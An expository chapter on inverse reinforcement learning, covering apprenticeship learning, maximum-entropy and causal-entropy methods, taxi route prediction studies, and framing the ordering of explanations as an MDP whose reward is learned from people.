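The driving experiment was closer to real use, because it had a human demonstrator and no known reward. One of the researchers drove a simulated car on a three-lane motorway at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car could take any lane or drive off the road on either side. The reward had 15 features, five for the car's position across the road and ten for the distance to the nearest car in its lane.

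The driver demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. "Nice" meant avoiding collisions above all, then preferring the right lane, the middle lane, the left lane, and the grass, in that order. "Nasty" meant hitting as many cars as possible. "Right lane nice" meant staying in the right lane but leaving the road to avoid cars, and "right lane nasty" meant driving on the grass and coming back to hit them. "Middle lane" meant staying in the middle lane and ignoring other cars. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds and chose a policy by inspection.

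| Style | Time in collision, human | Time in collision, learned | Weight on collisions | Weight on middle lane | Weight on right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 | 0.008 | 0.032 |
| Nasty | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 | 0.049 | 0.058 |
| Right lane nice | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.106 | −0.039 | 0.093 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.108 | −0.067 | 0.059 |
| Middle lane | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.009 | 0.813 | −0.510 |

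Abbeel and Ng report that the learned policies reproduced every style. They had no true reward to score the policies against, so they judged this by eye, having also selected the policies by eye. The feature expectations support their judgement reasonably well, but the match is not exact. For example, the human demonstrating the "nasty" style spent 47 per cent of the time in the right lane, while the learned policy spent 58 per cent.

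Abbeel and Ng also say that the weights generally make intuitive sense, while noting that their theory guarantees nothing about them. The signs of the collision weights look right. They are negative for the two nice styles and positive for the two nasty ones, and the weight for the driver who ignored other cars is near zero. The finer details are less convincing. The nice driver was supposed to prefer the middle lane to the left, but the weights for those lanes are almost identical, at 0.0078 and 0.0077. The middle-lane driver never entered either of the other lanes, so the demonstration contains no evidence about which is worse. The weights are nevertheless −0.510 for the right lane and −0.277 for the left. Read as a description of the driver, they would imply a preference for the left lane over the right that the data cannot support.

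### Choosing the reward features

Everything so far assumes that the designer has listed the right features. If the true reward is close to a weighted sum of them, the guarantee weakens only in proportion to the error. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, object that it is unrealistic to expect designers to know the features precisely, and that the method needs even their scales to be correct. Scales matter because the algorithm measures a single distance over all the features. For example, recording the time beside traffic in seconds instead of minutes makes a mismatch in that feature count sixty times as much.

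A feature that the apprentice cannot match causes a different problem. Arbital's example is a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the program can't learn to collect it. Because collecting the star then most clearly distinguishes the human from the program, the algorithm rewards it heavily. The program may chase stars and finish with few points, even if it could have equalled the human's score.

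Later methods remove some of these burdens. Ho and colleagues improve one policy in small steps instead of solving the forward problem again in every round. Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, do the same and also learn the features from data. Their weights are the expert's feature expectations minus the learner's, as in the projection version. Given one demonstration per task and no record of the actions, their method scored on average 16 per cent higher than its competitors over ten simulated control tasks. But learned features are harder to interpret than minutes beside traffic, so learning them helps more with imitating the expert than with understanding the expert.

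### Improving on the expert

In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also keeps the apprentice from doing much better than the expert. Suppose the woman often takes a wrong turn that adds time both on foot and beside traffic. An apprentice who matches her averages will waste the same amount of time. Anyone who knows that both features are bad can skip the detour and do better than her, whatever the value of *c*.

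Syed and Schapire's method uses this kind of knowledge. The designer writes every feature so that more of it is better, for example "not in a collision" instead of "in a collision". The unknown weights are then all zero or positive, and they sum to 1. The apprentice looks for the mixture ψ with the best result under the least favourable weights:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E]

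This is a two-player game in which an opponent picks the reward that minimizes the apprentice's value minus the expert's. v* is never negative because the apprentice can always copy the expert and score zero. Given enough rounds and demonstrations, the apprentice's value is at least the expert's plus v* − ε. When some policy beats the expert on every feature, v* is positive and the apprentice is likely to do better than the expert.

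The algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which this policy does worst relative to the expert. The result is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows with log *k* rather than *k* log *k*, so the algorithm needs far fewer rounds when there are many features.

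Syed and Schapire compared their algorithm with the projection version in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One demonstrator drove fast and was indifferent to collisions, having 1.1 per second. The projection version also had 1.1 per second, while Syed and Schapire's had 0.5 at the same speed. Another demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The projection version copied this, but Syed and Schapire's drove at medium speed, had no collisions and stayed on the road. It drove exactly the same way without a demonstrator, so its good driving came entirely from the signs of the feature weights.

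In 2008 Syed and colleagues turned the same game into a single linear program, which was up to a hundred times faster. It did worse than the 2007 algorithm when the expert was far from optimal. When the demonstrator was fast but careless, the average scores over random weights were 8.25 for the demonstrator, 8.84 for the linear program and 9.83 for the 2007 algorithm.

These improvements require the designer to know the signs. A designer who is unsure about a feature can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the apprentice returns to imitating the expert. A wrong sign is worse than an unknown one, since an apprentice that counts collisions as good may learn to crash even when the expert drives carefully.

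## Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm accepts any mixture of policies that matches the expert's feature expectations, and usually many mixtures do. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an extreme example. Suppose a driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by driving in circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crossing 12 bridges in a single trip, while avoiding interstates and bridges on every other trip.

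People are also inconsistent. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students which route they would take between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or just after snow. In each situation, none of the seven routes was chosen by more than eight students, and only six students gave the same answer every time. There may be no reward that makes such varied choices optimal and also clearly better than the alternatives.

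Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) dealt with both problems in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* by assigning a probability to every trajectory. The Arizona State group later fitted a version of this model to people's explanations.

### The least committed distribution

The entropy of a probability distribution measures how evenly it spreads over the possible outcomes. With two routes, entropy is 0 when everybody takes the same one and reaches its maximum of ln 2, about 0.69, when half take each. Ziebart and colleagues choose the distribution over trajectories that has the greatest entropy among those that match the observed feature totals. Any other choice would favour some trajectories without support from the totals. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) mentions a second justification, which is that if an adversary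 could pick the true distribution from those that fit the data, predicting with the maximum-entropy one would minimise the expected log loss, a standard penalty for giving low probability to what actually happens.

Write τ for a trajectory, f(τ) for its list of feature totals, and f̃ for the average of these totals over the demonstrations. The problem is then to

maximise −Σ P(τ) ln P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̃ and Σ P(τ) = 1

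where each sum runs over all possible trajectories. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the entropy, multiplied by an unknown number. The multipliers for the feature totals form a list θ, and the multiplier for the last constraint is μ. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each P(τ) is zero:

−ln P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + μ = 0

Solving for P(τ) gives exp(θ·f(τ)) times a constant, and the constant must make the probabilities sum to 1. Therefore

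P(τ) = exp(θ·f(τ)) / Z(θ), with Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(τ))

Z is the partition function. The multipliers θ are the reward weights, because the weighted sum of features θ·f(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Trajectories with equal rewards are equally probable, and each extra point of reward multiplies the probability by e, about 2.72. Trajectories with low reward are unlikely, but every trajectory has a nonzero probability.

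Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning uses a distribution over trajectories and returns a single list of weights. Gammelli and colleagues incorrectly introduce it as a search for a distribution over reward functions.

The least committed distribution may not be the true one. In the earlier example, the driver's only reward feature is speed, and the average is 50. If the possible speeds are 30, 50 and 70, the maximum-entropy distribution assigns a third of the days to each. This is wrong for a driver who always drives at 50, and also for one who alternates between 30 and 70. An observer could tell these drivers apart only by adding another feature, such as the square of the speed.

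### Fitting the weights

Ziebart and colleagues find θ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations as probable as possible. The average log probability of a demonstration is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − ln Z(θ)

The derivative of ln Z(θ) is the average of f(τ) under the model, so the gradient of L is

observed feature totals − feature totals expected under the model

If demonstrators cross more bridges than the model predicts, a step along the gradient raises the weight on bridges. At the maximum, the gradient is zero and the model's expected totals match the demonstrators', as the original constraint required. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee therefore also applies to the fitted model.

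The second derivative of L is minus the variance of the feature totals (or minus their covariance matrix, when there are several features), so L is concave. Gradient ascent therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum lower than the global one.

Suppose 75 per cent of people walk to the station along the river and 25 per cent take the main road. The only reward feature is 1 for the river and 0 for the main road, so its observed average is 0.75. With θ = 0, the model gives each route a probability of 0.5, and the gradient is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. Adding the whole gradient to θ gives θ = 0.25. The river's probability rises to 0.56 and the gradient shrinks to 0.19. The steps end when

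exp(θ) / (exp(θ) + 1) = 0.75

which gives exp(θ) = 3, so θ = ln 3, or about 1.10.

Because people use both routes, Ng and Russell's optimality condition would force θ to be 0, even though the river route is three times as popular. Maximum entropy also gives a definite answer for the woman who drinks tea on 60 per cent of mornings. Its weight on tea is always ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than its weight on coffee, whereas the tastes inferred by Abbeel and Ng's algorithm depended on where it started.

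When people are perfectly consistent, no finite weight fits best. If everyone walked along the river, a larger θ would always fit better. The same applies to the woman who goes home through the park every evening. Ziebart and colleagues keep the weights finite by subtracting a penalty that grows with the square of each weight. The size of the weight on a feature that demonstrators always choose then depends largely on the penalty.

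### The backward and forward passes

The gradient requires an average over all trajectories, and there are usually too many to list. Twenty junctions with two exits each allow more than a million routes. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing them by working backwards from the destination and then forwards from the start.

A small road network illustrates the calculation. A driver at A can cross a bridge straight to B, or take a road to a fork where two streets lead to B. All three routes have a reward of 0.

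1. The backward pass gives each place a number, which is the sum of exp(reward) over all ways of finishing the trip from there. B gets 1. The fork gets 1 + 1 = 2, one for each street. A gets 1 for the bridge plus 2 for the fork, a total of 3, which is Z.
2. Each action's share of the number at its starting place is its probability. At A, the driver takes the bridge with probability 1/3 and the road to the fork with probability 2/3. At the fork, each street has probability 1/2.
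3. The forward pass starts with one driver at A and applies these probabilities. It sends 1/3 of a driver over the bridge and 2/3 to the fork, and then 1/3 down each street.

When a step has a nonzero reward, the backward pass multiplies the number at the next place by exp(reward of the step). The amount of computation grows with the number of roads and the length of the trip, not with the number of routes.

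The forward pass gives the expected number of uses of each road. Multiplying these by each road's features and summing over roads gives the expected feature totals. Suppose half of the recorded drivers cross the bridge, and "crosses the bridge" is the only feature. The gradient at θ = 0 is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, so θ rises. The fit ends at θ = ln 2, where the bridge's weight, e^θ = 2, equals the combined weight of the two streets.

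### Comparing whole routes or single actions

Other researchers had already used exponentials in IRL, but applied them to one action at a time. In the Bayesian IRL of Ramachandran and Amir (2007), the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q\*), where Q\* is the value of taking the action and behaving optimally afterwards.

The two models assign different probabilities to routes in the network above, which follows an example by Ziebart and colleagues. Maximum entropy gives each of the three equal routes a probability of 1/3. In the action-based model, the bridge and the road to the fork have equal values at A, so each gets 1/2, and each street after the fork gets 1/4. On the return trip, the driver chooses among all three routes at B, so the action-based model gives each 1/3. The action-based model therefore gives the same routes different probabilities in the two directions, even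 though their rewards are the same.

The choice of model also changes the inferred reward. If half of the drivers cross the bridge on the way from A to B, an observer who uses the action-based model will conclude that drivers are indifferent to bridges, because that model already predicts an even split at θ = 0. An observer who fits the maximum-entropy model to the same data will conclude that drivers like bridges.

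Ziebart and colleagues call the fork's effect label bias, a term from work on labelling text. They object that the action-based model may not give the best route the highest probability. If one street were very slightly better than the bridge, the model would still make the bridge about twice as probable as that street. They add that fitting the model is not a convex problem, so an algorithm can settle on a poor answer.

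Maximum entropy has a drawback too, because its probabilities depend on how the observer counts routes. If the map shows one of the streets as two parallel lanes, the model treats them as separate routes and the bridge's probability falls from 1/3 to 1/4, though nothing has changed for the driver. Neither model is right in all cases, and the choice between them depends partly on which predicts people's behavior better.

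### Random transitions and causal entropy

The derivation so far assumes that transitions are deterministic. When they are random, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiply exp(θ·f(τ)) by the probabilities of the transitions in the trajectory. They present this as an approximation for cases where randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer explain how it fails with an example adapted from Ziebart's doctoral thesis. A traveller can reach a goal worth 1 point by a long, safe path. A shortcut leads to the goal half the time and to a disaster worth −100 the other half. Without discounting, the 2008 model assigns the three possible trajectories these weights.

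| Trajectory | Weight | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe path | exp(1) = 2.72 | 2/3 |
| Shortcut, reaches goal | 0.5 × exp(1) = 1.36 | 1/3 |
| Shortcut, disaster | 0.5 × exp(−100) | practically 0 |

Nobody can behave like this, because a traveller who takes the shortcut meets disaster half the time, yet the model treats the safe outcome as something she can choose for a penalty of only ln 2 points.

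The remedy is maximum causal entropy, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in 2010. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the person's choices, given what she knows when she makes them:

H = E[−Σₜ γᵗ ln π(aₜ|sₜ)]

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability of her action in her current state. Ordinary entropy also counts the randomness of the environment. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) puts it, this is a "bonus entropy" that can draw a learned policy towards places where outcomes are very random. Maximising causal entropy while matching the feature expectations leads to these equations:

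Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

The first is an ordinary Bellman equation that averages over the possible next states s′. The second replaces the usual maximum over actions with a "soft" maximum, which is slightly higher when several options are good. In the example, the shortcut is now worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 100 = −49.5 and the safe path is worth 1, so the probability of taking the shortcut is about 10⁻²².

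When transitions are certain, V is the logarithm of the number from the backward pass, and the two models are identical, as *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes. The action probabilities resemble Ramachandran and Amir's, but Q here accounts for all later options instead of only the best one. At A in the road network, the road to the fork is worth ln 2 and the bridge 0, so each route still has a probability of 1/3.

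### An error in the published algorithm

In *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) found that the 2008 algorithm does not compute the 2008 model's exact expectations when transitions are random. They report that Ziebart confirmed this.

The shortcut example shows that the problem is in the forward pass. The backward pass gives the shortcut a probability of 1/3. The forward pass then applies the real odds and sends half of these travellers, 1/6 of the total, to disaster, but under the model's own distribution practically none meet disaster. Snoswell and colleagues prove that the published algorithm is wrong with an environment where every action leads to every state with equal probability. The algorithm computes the same state frequencies there for every reward, although in the model they should depend on the reward. Their exact algorithm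 multiplies the total weight of all ways of reaching a step by the weight of the step and the total weight of all ways of continuing from it.

They compared the algorithms on FrozenLake, a test in which an agent crosses a slippery 4-by-4 grid. They measured the value lost, summed over the states, by following the learned reward instead of the true one. With 50 demonstrations, the loss was 55 for the exact algorithm, 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 revision of it.

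This is a large improvement on one small problem, but the exact algorithm still fits a model that overstates the chance of good luck. In the environment where actions make no difference, an observer would actually see equal state frequencies whatever the reward. The remaining error on FrozenLake may have the same cause. The optimal policy reached the goal in about 82 per cent of attempts, and the error fell to zero when Snoswell and colleagues removed the failed attempts from the demonstrations. The model probably treated some of the agent's bad luck as preference. Gleave and Toyer recommend causal entropy whenever transitions are random.

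### The taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues developed the method to model how drivers choose routes. They gave GPS recorders to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose experience ranged from one month to 40 years. The drivers covered over 100,000 miles in about three months. The researchers matched the recordings to a map with more than 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30 per cent of these as too short, too noisy or too circular.

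The reward had 22 features covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. The researchers assumed the weights were the same for every destination and driver. They fitted the weights to 20 per cent of the remaining trips, then used them to predict the routes of the rest from their starting points and destinations.

| Model | Distance predicted correctly | Trips at least 90% correct | Average log probability |
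|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-margin model is fitted so that each recorded route scores better than its alternatives by a clear margin. Maximum entropy significantly outperformed every other model on each measure, but it beat the action-based model on distance by only about one percentage point. The difference in log probability is more substantial, making a typical recorded route nearly three times as probable.

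The predicted routes were correct for 78.79 per cent of the distance, but only 53 per cent of them were at least 90 per cent correct. Rawat and Rust inaccurately summarise the result as correct predictions for nearly 80 per cent of paths.

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues added the time of day, accidents, congestion and road closures, and gave every road segment a feature of its own. The model then predicted 82.6 per cent of the distance correctly. They also increased the training share from 20 to 80 per cent of trips, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the extra features alone. Predicting the driver's next turn gives a cleaner comparison. The model was right 91.0 per cent of the time without the information on time and traffic and 93.2 per cent with it. The best model that only counted earlier turns at each junction was right 86.2 per cent of the time.

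Snoswell and colleagues ran a similar study on 19,359 taxi trips in Porto. Their exact algorithm predicted routes best, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than assuming drivers took the shortest route. This casts more doubt on the published algorithm than on the Pittsburgh figures, because the Pittsburgh team compared each recorded route with a limited set of reasonably good ones rather than with every possible path.

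Both studies measured how well the models predict routes, because nobody knows the drivers' true reward. Some of the weights are easy to interpret, though. In the first Pittsburgh study, each additional road segment carried the same penalty as 1.4 seconds of driving, which discourages routes with many short streets.

The evidence outside driving was weaker at first. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues modelled how 12,248 people in an American survey spent a day. Their model needed an average of 118.3 bits to encode a day's activities, against 122.6 for a model that predicted each activity from the one before. Ziebart's model also used each person's age and gender and the time of day, which may account for the small gain.

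### Neural-network rewards

A weighted sum of 22 features cannot express everything a driver cares about. The maximum-likelihood view allows any reward function with adjustable parameters, including a neural network. The gradient is still a difference between the demonstrations and the model, but the sum of the reward's derivatives with respect to those parameters along the trajectory replaces each feature total. Gleave and Toyer point out that the maximum-entropy argument no longer applies to such a reward, though the method still seems to work well in practice. The optimization problem is also no longer convex.

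The passes are another obstacle because they require a list of all states and their transition probabilities. Guided cost learning, which Finn, Levine and Abbeel introduced in 2016, replaces them with sampling. A policy generates trajectories, and each trajectory's weight is exp(reward) divided by the policy's probability of generating it. Suppose the policy in the station example takes each route half the time and θ is ln 3. A river trajectory then has a weight of 3/0.5 = 6, and a main-road trajectory has a weight of 1/0.5 = 2. The weighted share of river trips is 6/8 = 0.75, which is the correct value. Guided cost learning improves the policy in small steps, as Ho and colleagues' method does.

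Adversarial IRL, the method that Fu and colleagues tested on the simulated ant, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's actions from the policy's. The classifier estimates the probability that an action came from the expert as

D(s,a) = exp f(s,a) / (exp f(s,a) + π(a|s))

where f is a neural network. Meanwhile the policy learns to produce actions that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. If training succeeds completely, the two are indistinguishable, D is 1/2 everywhere, and f equals the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. This is Q − V, which includes the value of later steps as well as the immediate reward. Fu and colleagues therefore add a term to f to absorb the later value. Rawat and Rust note that this is certain to isolate the reward only when transitions are deterministic and the reward depends on the state alone.

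A network can score well without learning what the expert wants. Gleave and Toyer cite a test with a simulated hopping robot, where each attempt ends if the robot falls. A constant positive reward for every step before a fall is enough to produce seemingly competent hopping. Some network designs force the reward to be positive, so they can pass such a test regardless of what they learn from the demonstrations. Gleave and Toyer recommend tests in which every attempt has the same length.

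Rawat and Rust describe two recent attempts to learn about people's preferences from large neural networks. Liang and colleagues (2025) trained a simple choice model to reproduce the predictions of an adversarial IRL model, then read the preferences from the simple model's weights. Lee and colleagues (2026) studied readers of serialised fiction, who decide after each chapter whether to continue. Their network took the text of the chapters as input, and they fixed the reward for quitting at zero so that the other rewards had a definite meaning.

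### The method in 2026

Maximum-entropy IRL is now a standard tool, and Gammelli and colleagues teach it in their 2026 textbook. Much new work keeps the maximum-entropy principle but changes the reward or the setting. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds rewards from distances but still fits them with the maximum-entropy likelihood. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) extends the causal version to large populations whose members respond to the group's behaviour. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the approach to fraudsters, matching feature expectations estimated from samples.

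Rawat and Rust show that the causal version is nearly the same as a model economists have used since the 1980s, though the two fields explain the randomness differently. Gleave and Toyer treat a suboptimal action as a random mistake, whereas economists assume that each person makes the best choice for reasons the observer cannot see. In the station example, both explanations give θ = ln 3, but they lead to different advice. A signpost to the river would help the people on the main road if they are making a mistake, but not if they are stopping to buy milk.

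The fitted weights also reflect both how strongly people hold a preference and how consistently they act on it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a standard version in which all demonstrators share one reward but each has a consistency level β, and the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). The observer sets each β before fitting the reward. The same walks give a weight on the river of 1.10 with β = 1 and 0.55 with β = 2. If one group's weights are smaller than another's, its members may care less about the features or choose less consistently.

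## An explanation as a sequence of decisions

A taxi trip is easy to write as an MDP because the states are places on a map. Partway through an explanation, the state is what the listener believes so far, and the observer needs a way to represent it. Zakershahrak and colleagues took their representation from earlier work at Arizona State University on robots that explain their plans.

### Planning from different models

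*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) considers a robot and a person who plan the same task from different models. A model is a set of facts about the starting state, the goal, and each action's requirements, effects and cost. If the robot's plan is not the lowest-cost plan in the person's model, it looks wrong to them, and the robot has to explain. Earlier systems justified a plan using only the robot's own model, which Chakraborti and colleagues compare to a soliloquy.

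Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. To carry a block across a room, it picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves, and puts the block down. An operator who doesn't know about the risk sees no reason for the robot to tuck in its arm. Telling the operator that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain it. Once the operator knows this, their own best plan is the same as the robot's.

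An explanation is therefore a set of changes that bring the listener's model closer to the robot's. It is complete if the robot's plan π\* is optimal in the listener's updated model M̂:

cost(π\*, M̂) = cost\*(M̂)

The left side is the cost of the robot's plan in the updated model, and the right side is the lowest cost of any plan in that model. This process is called model reconciliation, although the two models need not end up identical. The Fetch operator still doesn't know that tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. If she later hears that moving requires a lowered torso, she will expect a separate step to lower it, and the robot's plan will look wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a stricter "monotonic" explanation, which no further true fact can undo. For Fetch, such an explanation must state both that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers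 it.

Their program searches for the smallest complete explanation. In a rover task where the models differed by ten facts, one or two were enough, but a delivery task with five differences needed four or five of them. Search time grows quickly with the number of differences between the models. On one problem, it rose from 18 seconds with three differences to nearly two hours with ten.

The program returns the facts as an unordered set and treats them as equally important. People consider some facts more important than others, according to the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020), which reports that there can be several smallest explanations and that users value them differently.

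### What went wrong in Monica's explanation

In her conversation with Amy, Monica mentions the car, then the weather, and only then the holiday that has closed the shops. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (Zhang and Zakershahrak, 2019) presents Amy's side of this as a planning problem in which her goal is to be happy and either outing achieves it.

| Outing | Requires | Cost | Cost with a car and dry weather |
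|---|---|---|---|
| Outlet shop | Not a holiday | 5 | 1 |
| Park | – | 10 | 9 |

At first Amy believes it is an ordinary day and knows nothing about the car or the weather, so her best plan is the outlet, at a cost of 5. As Monica talks, the cost of Amy's best plan stays at 5, falls to 1, then rises to 9, so the changes add up to 0 + 4 + 8 = 12. If Monica starts with the holiday instead, the cost rises to 10, stays there, then falls to 9, so the changes add up to 5 + 0 + 1 = 6.

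The holiday alone would make the park Amy's best plan, so it is already a complete explanation by the 2017 definition. Zhang and Zakershahrak also require the plan to have the same cost in both models, so Monica has to mention the car and the weather too.

They suggest several measures of effort, including the total change in cost and the total of the squared changes. If every fact raises the cost of the best plan, the plain total can't distinguish between orders, because it always equals the final cost minus the initial one. Squaring penalises large jumps, so it favours orders that spread the change evenly.

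Zhang and Zakershahrak tested the squared version on two rover problems, without human listeners. Compared with the shortest explanations, it reduced the average total from 97 to 83 on one problem but only from 33.9 to 33.5 on the other. Contrary to their claim, their search is not guaranteed to find the best order, because it can overestimate the remaining effort. It estimates this effort as half the square of the remaining cost gap, which they say is never too high. But for three remaining steps of 1, the estimate is 4.5, while the actual squared total is 3.

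### The explanation MDP

A designer who picks a formula for effort is guessing what people find hard. In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak and colleagues instead treated the formula as an unknown reward in an MDP.

| Part of the MDP | In an explanation | In Monica's case |
|---|---|---|
| State | The listener's current model | Amy thinks the shops are open |
| Action | Telling one fact | "Today is a holiday" |
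| Transition | The chance of each new model after the fact | Amy believes her |
| Goal | A model in which the explanation is complete | The park is Amy's best plan |
| Reward | Minus the effort of taking the fact in | Unknown |

A progressive explanation is a complete explanation whose facts are in the order that minimises the total effort:

minimise Σᵢ ρ(Mᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁)

Here Mᵢ is the listener's model before hearing a fact, Mᵢ₊₁ is the model after it, and ρ is the effort of getting from one to the other. The same fact can therefore take more or less effort to absorb depending on what the listener has already heard.

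Zakershahrak and colleagues also use the symbol ρ for the reward. Their definition minimises the sum of ρ, but their method for finding the best order maximises it. The two are consistent only if the reward is the negative of the effort, as in the table. This matters when interpreting the sign of a learned weight.

The MDP form also saves a lot of computation, because the backward and forward passes of maximum-entropy IRL need to visit only the combinations of facts the listener could have heard, not every order. Ten facts have about 3.6 million possible orders but only 1,024 combinations. If the listener always accepts what she hears, the transitions are deterministic, and the 2008 version of the method agrees with the later causal one. The transitions become random if she might mishear or doubt the explainer.

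As in the earlier applications of IRL, the reward is a weighted sum of features. Some features are specific to one task. In the group's escape-room task, the explainer reports dangerous places on a map, and these features describe where each new danger lies relative to those already reported. Other features, called plan distances, measure how much the listener's best plan changes when the explainer tells them a fact. Plan distances make sense for any planning task.

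### Three plan distances

Let πᵢ and πⱼ be the listener's best plans before and after a fact. Zakershahrak and colleagues use three distances between them.

The action distance compares how often each action occurs in the two plans:

d_action = Σₖ |Nᵢ(aₖ) − Nⱼ(aₖ)| / max(length of πᵢ, length of πⱼ)

where Nᵢ(aₖ) is the number of times that action aₖ occurs in πᵢ. The 2020 version of the paper divides by the larger plan cost instead of the larger length. That makes the result depend on the units of cost, a problem that the 2021 version avoids.

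The cost distance is the difference in cost between the two plans, each in its own model:

d_cost = |cost\*(Mᵢ) − cost\*(Mⱼ)|

The Levenshtein distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one plan into the other. If L(m, n) is the distance between the first *m* actions of πᵢ and the first *n* actions of πⱼ, then

L(m, n) = min{ L(m−1, n) + 1, L(m, n−1) + 1, L(m−1, n−1) + c }

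where c is 0 if action *m* of πᵢ is the same as action *n* of πⱼ, and 1 otherwise. If either plan has no actions, the distance is the length of the other.

Unlike the action distance, the Levenshtein distance takes account of the order of actions. Suppose a listener planned to fetch a key, fetch a torch and leave, and now plans to fetch the torch first. The action distance is 0, because the plans contain the same actions, but the Levenshtein distance is 2.

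### Six ways to report three blocked gates

A listener wants to leave a site by the best open gate. Gate A is the quickest, and B, C and D each take a minute longer than the one before. He believes all four are open, but fire has blocked A, B and C. The explainer can report one blocked gate at a time.

| Order of facts | Planned gate after each fact | Plan changes | Total change in cost | Total squared change in cost |
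|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | B, C, D | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| A, C, B | B, B, D | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B, A, C | A, C, D | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C, A, B | A, B, D | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B, C, A | A, A, D | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| C, B, A | A, A, D | 1 | 3 | 9 |

If the explainer begins with A, the listener switches to B, then has to give up B, and then C. If the explainer leaves A until last, the listener has already ruled out B and C and goes straight to D. Each plan has two actions, walking to a gate and leaving through it, and switching gates replaces both. Each change of plan therefore has an action distance and a Levenshtein distance of 2, so both distances rank the six orders the same way as the number of plan changes.

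The total change in cost does not rank the orders, because it is 3 minutes for all of them, since each blocked gate can only make the best plan slower. The squared version reverses this ranking and puts A, B, C first, which splits the increase into three small steps.

Plan changes don't account for Amy's annoyance either. She changes her destination once whether Monica mentions the holiday first or last. The orders that minimise plan changes at the gates put the decisive fact last, as Monica did. The cost distance explains why her order was bad but doesn't explain the gates. It isn't obvious which measure comes closest to the effort people actually make, which is a good reason to estimate the weights from people's explanations rather than pick a formula in advance.

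### What the model assumes

The explainer has to know the listener's model. Suppose the listener has parked by gate C and so prefers C, followed by A, B and D. The order C, B, A now makes him change his plan twice, while A, B, C, formerly the worst order, makes him change it only once. Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledged that a robot would have to learn the listener's model, but assumed for simplicity that the robot already had it.

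More recent work has tried to relax this assumption. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls it unrealistic for assistive robots, because people would find it cumbersome to set out everything they believe. The paper instead uses a large language model to predict how the user's beliefs differ from the robot's, based on the user's question and the robot's own information. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes looking for one explanation that works for several possible listener models.

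The explainer also gives one fact at a time, but in practice anyone at the gates would say "A, B and C are all blocked", and the listener would change his plan once.

Another assumption is that the listener replans after every fact. If he waits until the explainer has finished, he switches from A to D in all six cases, so the order doesn't affect his plan. Zakershahrak and colleagues treated this assumption as a hypothesis to test. They also assumed that each model has a single best plan and that the listener finds it.

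Finally, effort depends only on the current step. A third change of plan counts the same as a first, even if the listener is losing patience. Zakershahrak and colleagues call this assumption "quite restrictive for modeling human cognition". An observer could add the number of earlier changes to the state, but that would create many more states and require estimating more weights.

### Explaining while the plan is under way

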